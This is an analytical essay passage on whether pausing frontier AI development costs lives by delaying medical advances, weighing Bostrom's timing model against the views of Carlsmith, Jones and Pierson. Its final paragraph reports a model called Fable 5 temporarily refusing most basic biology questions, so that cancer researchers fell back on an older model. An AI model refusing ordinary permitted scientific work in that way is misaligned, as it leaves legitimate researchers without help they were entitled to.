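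The number of new gene therapy trials worldwide fell by roughly a fifth in 2000 and partly recovered the next year. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and the United States approved its first for an inherited disease in 2017. But Gelsinger's death can explain only part of that wait. In 1995, four years before he died, a review for the US National Institutes of Health concluded that no gene therapy had clearly been shown to work and urged more basic research. From 2002 onwards, several children treated in Paris and London developed leukaemia because the inserted gene had switched on cancer genes, a problem researchers would have had to solve even if Gelsinger had lived.

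The accident also changed what researchers worked on. James Wilson, who had led the trial, turned to different viruses for carrying genes into cells. His laboratory found one that is now used in a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy that the FDA approved in 2019. More care in 1999 might have saved Gelsinger's life and prevented the institute's shutdown, but care alone would not have produced a safer virus.

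Nuclear power is a similar case. Reactor orders in the United States began to collapse well before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor partly melted down but released little radiation. American utilities had ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only about a dozen from 1975 to 1978, all of which they later cancelled. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, interest rates were high, and construction costs had been rising steeply for years.

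The accident at Three Mile Island did slow reactor construction. Regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and demanded changes to reactors already under construction. Many of these took more than ten years to build, compared with about six or seven for earlier ones. Even so, nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from about 11% in 1979 to about 20% in the early 1990s, as utilities finished reactors they had started before the accident. Reactors also went from producing less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s, partly because their owners began to share safety lessons.

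In both cases the accident had a real effect, but the field already had other serious problems. Neither case shows how long a backlash against AI would last, but a simple calculation shows how long it would have to last for a slower pace to bring benefits sooner. Suppose a one-year delay at the frontier would otherwise delay a benefit by a year, but also reduces the chance of a serious accident from 30% to 20%. If the backlash to an accident would delay the benefit by five years, the lower risk saves half a year on average. The benefit then arrives half a year later overall, a pass-through of one half. For the pass-through to be negative, the backlash would have to last more than ten years, or the delay would have to reduce the chance of an accident by much more.

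It isn't clear that a slower pace would prevent such accidents. A model already in use can also cause one, and the researchers who treated Gelsinger could have followed their own rules without the rest of the field slowing down. Rao's slogan is most plausible if developers use the extra time to find and fix faults.

### Lost investment

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, apart from delaying benefits. Some mainly concern safety and politics. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. An exemption for national security could shift AI work to the military. One of the fourteen is that developers in other countries might carry on with the work, which would shorten the delay.

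Other effects of a pause could make people wait longer than the pause lasts. Some, such as a loss of investment, would first delay the capability, which doesn't strictly raise the pass-through, but patients would still wait longer. If developers stop for a year and then work at half speed for two years because their funding has shrunk, the one-year pause causes a two-year delay.

Bostrom mentions a recession after a pause, and wolajacy (2026) develops the argument about money in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. In the post, wolajacy attributes AI progress to cheaper computing and growing investment, and argues that investment will be hard to restart once it slows because it depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would therefore probably cause an *AI winter*, a collapse in funding and interest, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress.

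AI has had such winters before, notably in the 1970s and late 1980s. Funders left then mainly because the technology had disappointed them, whereas today's developers have many paying customers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The company could probably survive a short pause without new investors.

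A long pause would be more dangerous, because Anthropic has planned for growth. Before selling shares to the public, the company disclosed plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026), while Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. These sums equal about eight to twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If a pause kept revenue from growing, Anthropic might have to cancel orders, and its suppliers might then build fewer data centres.

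Investors have so far tolerated gentle measures. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the company's 14-day waiting period and postponed pretraining run (Michael Parekh, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026). But one morning's share price is weak evidence of how investors would react to a real pause, and nobody has measured how quickly money would return after one.

A company could also try to keep its momentum during a pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which a company stops capability research but moves its staff to products and alignment (making AI act as intended) instead of firing them. The company resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause too. Meanwhile, it could improve products based on existing models, though investors might still leave.

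### A halt that doesn't end

A temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban without anyone planning it. Bostrom compares the process to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the day to restart arrives, people may find the immediate danger more vivid than the distant benefit and postpone the restart again. This could happen even if everyone has consistent preferences, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation may prefer to wait a few more decades.

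He thinks competition would probably prevent this in most cases. A company that pauses while it is ahead will start again when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of public hostility to AI. He thinks a strictly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

Grace thinks the risk is low. She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She argues that forever is a long time, and that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so useful. She admits she may be missing something.

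Her argument is convincing about centuries but weaker about decades, and a patient with ten years to live can't wait decades. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes some advocates' plans for a global pause that would ideally last decades, or that they would "fortify" so it could last indefinitely.

Restrictions on a technology can last months or decades. In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, and called for a conference to discuss the risks and decide what to do next. It met in February 1975, and most of the work then resumed under safety rules. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 without setting an end date, and no president ordered an end to the ban until 2025. These are only analogies, but they suggest that a pause is safer for patients if it ends unless someone renews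 it.

Even a small risk of a very long halt can greatly increase the expected length of a pause. If a pause planned to last one year has a 5% chance of lasting thirty, its expected length is almost two and a half years. Nobody knows the real probability, so Bostrom and Grace can only offer arguments that it is worrying or low.

### Rules that slow useful applications

Bostrom also fears badly designed rules that add cost and paperwork and slow useful applications without reducing the real dangers. Such rules raise the pass-through. Suppose a one-year pause comes with a new licence for all medical AI, which takes 18 months to obtain. A diagnostic tool that needs the next model then reaches hospitals two and a half years late. A tool that runs on an existing model is 18 months late, even though the pause didn't delay its model.

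Researchers have measured this kind of side effect in other areas. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the European Union's data protection law caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. This shows that rules can discourage products on a large scale, though privacy may be worth that loss, and a law on frontier training need not affect apps at all.

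Leicht points out that governments could slow the frontier without imposing burdensome safety requirements on developers. He worries more that politicians without a workable plan will respond to a crisis with a blunt measure, such as banning the release of new models. That would withhold models that developers have already trained.

### Catching up after a pause

A pause could also delay the benefits by less than its own length. If chips and algorithms keep improving while developers train no new models, progress may be very fast once training resumes and may make up part of the lost time.

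Suppose developers pause development for a year but keep buying chips, and their computing power grows 2.6-fold, the annual growth in total capacity that Li reports. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, research would resume about 1.6 times as fast as before the pause.

| When the capability would arrive without the pause | Delay caused by a one-year pause |
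|---|---|
| Immediately | 12 months |
| After 1 year | 8 months |
| After 2 years | 5 months |
| After 5 years | about 6 weeks |

In a one-year pause, developers lose a year of research at today's relatively slow speed and make it up faster later, when they have far more chips. Distant benefits are therefore delayed by much less than a year, while those that are almost ready are delayed by the full year. The growth in chips has been measured, but the rest of this argument is assumed, and nobody has observed how fast frontier development restarts after a pause.

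This calculation assumes investors keep paying for chips during the pause, which wolajacy doubts. If the stock of chips stopped growing for that year, developers would restart at the old speed and every capability would arrive a full year late. A pause can't both drive investors away and leave developers with far more computing power, so people who fear one of these effects have less reason to fear the other.

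Bostrom counts a rebound among the dangers of a pause. He thinks explosive progress afterwards could be riskier than steady progress throughout, and the world would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first. New models would also arrive closer together, so hospitals and firms could lose some of the time that developers had recovered by waiting to see which model was worth installing.

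## Putting a number on the cost of delay

Bostrom has gone further than most in calculating what people now alive lose by waiting. He estimates that without superintelligence they would live another 40 years on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at about 0.07% a year, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

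Suppose that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability *x*, and otherwise succeeds. Launching it now raises remaining life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%. The threshold is still about 97% if success gives people 1,200 years, the lower end of the 1,200 to 1,400 range Bostrom gave in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026). Whether AI defeats ageing at all matters much more than the exact lifespan. If success only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33%.

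Bostrom seems to have been unsure how firmly to state the conclusion. In the version of the paper on his website, he calls it "clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the version he posted on a forum, he calls it "plausible".

### How long Bostrom would wait

A threshold of 97% doesn't mean that people should launch at a risk of 96%, because they may be able to wait until the risk is lower. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. These are the delays that give people now alive the longest life expectancy:

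| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting gains nothing if safety research makes hardly any progress, and if progress is very fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch. Long delays make sense between these extremes, when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

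Bostrom's advice to move fast and then pause comes from a more elaborate version, in which researchers learn much more once they have the finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is ten years away and the risk starts at 20%. The risk falls by 10% a year until the system exists, then at a rate of 70% a year for a few months and 25% a year for the year after that. The best plan is to pause for about three and a half months before deployment. If developers could also choose when the system arrives, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Nobody can skip ten years of research, but the scenario shows why he would rather wait after the system is built than before.

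### If the cures come ten years later

In the basic model, mortality falls on the day of the launch. But Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. These delays seem likely to apply to slightly smarter systems too.

He could answer, as Amodei does, that much stronger drugs would get through trials faster, but he doesn't make this argument in the paper. He says in a footnote that a real launch would probably be gradual and that his reasoning should still apply.

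Adding a lag to his model tests whether it does. Suppose the treatments arrive ten years after a successful launch. His figure of 40 years implies that people die at a rate of 1/40 a year until then, so about 22% die before the treatments arrive. After a successful launch, people can still expect their original 40 years, plus a 78% chance of another 1,360, which comes to about 1,100 years instead of 1,400. The threshold becomes 1 − 40/1,100.

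| Remaining life after success | Threshold if treatments come at once | Threshold with a ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 96% |
| 60 years | 33% | 28% |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 31% |

The lag hardly changes the result for someone who values all years of life equally, because the gain is still enormous after losing a fifth of it. The lag matters more to people who care less about the distant future, because it pushes the extra years further away (see the last row).

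Nor does a fixed lag make waiting harmless. Each further year of delay still costs the lives of 2.5% of the people who would have lived to receive the treatments. The lag therefore leaves the best delay almost unchanged. The next table takes a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, and changes only the benefit:

| What a successful launch brings | Best delay before launch |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, at once | 8 months |
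| 1,400 years, after a ten-year lag | 9 months |
| The same, but three years of slack in the launch date | 3 years |
| The same, but a pass-through of 0.5 instead of slack | a little over 6 years |
| 60 years, at once | almost 11 years |

A pass-through below 1 proportionally reduces the yearly harm from waiting, and this changes the best delay far more than the lag does. With three years of slack, for example, waiting doesn't harm patients until the slack runs out. By then the risk is about 15%, low enough in this model that waiting longer would do more harm than good.

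So pointing out that trials take a decade does little to rebut Bostrom's conclusion. A critic needs to show that the treatments would arrive at about the same time even if superintelligence came later, or that they would add decades of life rather than centuries.

A lag between the launch and the treatments does weaken another of Bostrom's arguments. He thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. An 85-year-old has roughly a 10% chance of dying each year. Assuming for simplicity that this risk never rises, if treatments come with the launch, a year's delay lowers the person's chance of receiving them by 10 percentage points. If treatments come ten years after the launch, the person has only a 35% chance of living to see them,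 and a year's delay lowers that chance by 3.5 points.

That is still a serious loss to the person concerned. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their families and others who had to decide for them tended to underestimate how much they wanted to live.

### When weaker AI already saves lives

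If weaker systems did reduce deaths, fewer lives would be lost by waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. They might then prefer to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when doing so would be much safer. Deaths would continue at today's rate for the first five years and at about a tenth of that rate for the other 45, so about as many people would die during the whole wait as now die in nine and a half years.

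Treatments could matter before they were in use, as long as people expected them. During a pause, hospitals could test drugs that existing models had helped to design, and good results would strengthen the case for waiting longer. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is still decades away. He calculates how it would change the best delay but doesn't estimate how likely it is, which is a large gap in a paper about timing.

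### Deaths per year of delay

Bostrom's yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, is much too high for the next few years. Applied to eight billion people, it gives 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. The average person has about 40 years left, but most people are young or middle-aged and will die much later, so fewer than 1 in 40 will die in the next year. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the actual rate, about 0.75% a year, when he takes up Bostrom's argument. For a short delay, using the actual rate reduces the estimated cost as much as lowering the pass-through from 1 to 0.3 would.

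A simple estimate of the lives lost can start from actual deaths:

**extra deaths ≈ deaths per year × share AI could prevent × pass-through × years of delay**

About 62 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, and 30% of a delay at the frontier reached patients, each year of delay would cost about 9 million lives. Both inputs are illustrative. Other values that informed people might defend give very different answers:

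| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Pass-through 0.1 | Pass-through 0.3 | Pass-through 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 million | 2 million | 6 million |
| 50% | 3 million | 9 million | 31 million |
| 90% | 6 million | 17 million | 56 million |

The largest figure is 90 times the smallest, and the table leaves out the case where pass-through is zero. Each figure is the total number of deaths from a one-year delay. Many of those deaths would occur years after the pause, among patients waiting for treatments they would otherwise already have had.

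Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays capabilities by only two or three days. If that is right, the middle figure in the table implies about 50,000 to 75,000 extra deaths.

Counting only cancer deaths gives a lower starting figure. *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, puts them at almost 10 million a year. In it, Tristan Harris examines what accelerationists call the "invisible graveyard", the people who die because nobody developed a technology sooner. Amodei suggested in 2024 that AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95%. If that is right, a year's delay would mean up to 9.5 million more deaths at a pass-through of 1, and just under 3 million at 0.3.

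An average pass-through also hides large differences between diseases. Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Their families need clean water, vaccines, nurses and money more than a better AI model, so the pass-through for most of these deaths is probably close to zero. For Alzheimer's disease, which still has no treatment that stops the damage, it could be close to 1. An average of 0.3 might mean that delay has no effect on 70% of the preventable deaths and its full effect on the rest.

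Another weakness of counting deaths is that treatments can only postpone death, and the number of people who die waiting is the same however much longer they would have lived. People saved from cancer at 75 might live to 85, whereas people saved from ageing itself might live for centuries. At the actual death rate, and with a pass-through of 1, the average person would lose 0.75% of the extra life the treatments would give if they came a year later. If the treatments would give 1,360 extra years, that loss is about ten years each. If they would give 20, it is about eight weeks.

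### Growth or longer lives

Most of the loss from delay is probably in health rather than income, at least for people who are already comfortable. The economist Charles Jones compared the two in "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" (2024). In his simplest example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year people use it, and they have to choose when to stop.

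The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should use AI for 40 years. Incomes would then be about 55 times as high, and humanity would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, a common assumption in economics, they should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%, because a person who already has a good house and enough to eat gains less from a second house than from staying alive.

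Jones also considered AI that makes people live longer. According to Bostrom's summary, this greatly increases the risk that people should be willing to take. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does, because each one is another year to enjoy everything else.

Growth is worth relatively little to the rich in Jones's example, so for them the case for speed depends heavily on longer lives. That makes pass-through in medicine more important. But new treatments have to go through trials, hospitals and regulators, which many other uses of AI can avoid. In poor countries, a doubling of income could pay for food, schooling and existing medicines, so delayed growth might hurt people there more than it hurts the people in Jones's example.

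### Who thinks the loss is worth it

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts that restraint would mean real losses for people alive today. He criticises supporters of restraint who talk as though it would be worthwhile even at a risk of 1% or less, however slowly that risk was falling. But he thinks the losses are small enough that at least a few years of delay, and possibly many more, would be justified if developers could coordinate the slowdown well.

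He supposes that safe superintelligence would end all death immediately. About 0.75% of people would then die because of a year's delay, so counting only those deaths, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. He also allows for a 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe ending civilisation, and concludes that a reduction of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year would be enough to justify delay. He thinks safety researchers could easily achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

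Carlsmith is generous to the other side in assuming that AI would prevent every death and that each day of delay in AI development would delay patients' treatment by a full day. If we assume, for illustration, that AI would prevent half of deaths and that 30% of the delay would reach patients, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of only 0.11% of people. His conclusion about present-day people would then hold even if safety research progressed much more slowly than he expects.

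Carlsmith also points out that restraint delays only the benefits that people can't get from safer kinds of AI. He cites Anthony Aguirre's proposal to build narrower tools instead of systems that are at once general, highly capable and able to act on their own. If the narrower tools could find new cancer drugs, patients would lose much less from a pause on other AI. Carlsmith suspects that these tools would deliver less than Aguirre hopes, and he warns supporters of restraint against playing down what people would have to give up.

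His deeper disagreement with Bostrom is about whose interests count. He calls it a "morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole future is at risk. Bostrom answered a similar objection in the discussion under the paper. He said he wouldn't endorse the perspective of existing people as the correct one, all things considered, but thought it worth studying as part of a more complex view.

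Others defend that perspective more strongly. One commenter argued that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and took falling birth rates as a sign that few are trying to maximise the number of their descendants. The forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that even if AI replaced humanity, this would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive rather than for the whole future, because AI could still spread across the universe. The number of people who would die during a delay is the same on either view, but the two sides disagree about what to weigh it against.

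Emma Pierson, a professor who works on AI and medicine, hopes for delays in AI development even though she has more at stake than most participants in this debate. In her June 2026 Atlantic essay, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she describes carrying a mutation that gives her a very high risk of several cancers. She was 35, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. Her mother, who has the same mutation, got breast cancer at 45. Amodei was once Pierson's mentor, and they had shared a dream of using AI to detect cancer.

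Part of her reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. She says most of the AI experts in a survey she advised also expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Chess programs can generate unlimited data by playing against themselves, but cancer researchers have to wait for biological experiments and trials, and can't experiment freely on patients. She also thinks scientists haven't yet taken full advantage of the AI they already have, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and systems that match radiologists at reading many kinds of scan.

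In terms of the estimate above, Pierson is arguing that the pass-through is low and that AI could prevent a smaller share of deaths in the near future. Her reasons support both claims, but they don't show that either number is close to zero, because slow trials don't by themselves lower the pass-through. She also doesn't claim that delay would do no harm. She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, and writes that she would cheer for more powerful systems if curing cancer were all they did.

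She also gives an example of a stronger model that was, for a time, less useful to cancer researchers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it feared people might use the model to develop biological weapons, so it temporarily blocked answers to most basic questions about biology. Researchers who wanted help with those questions had to go back to an older model.
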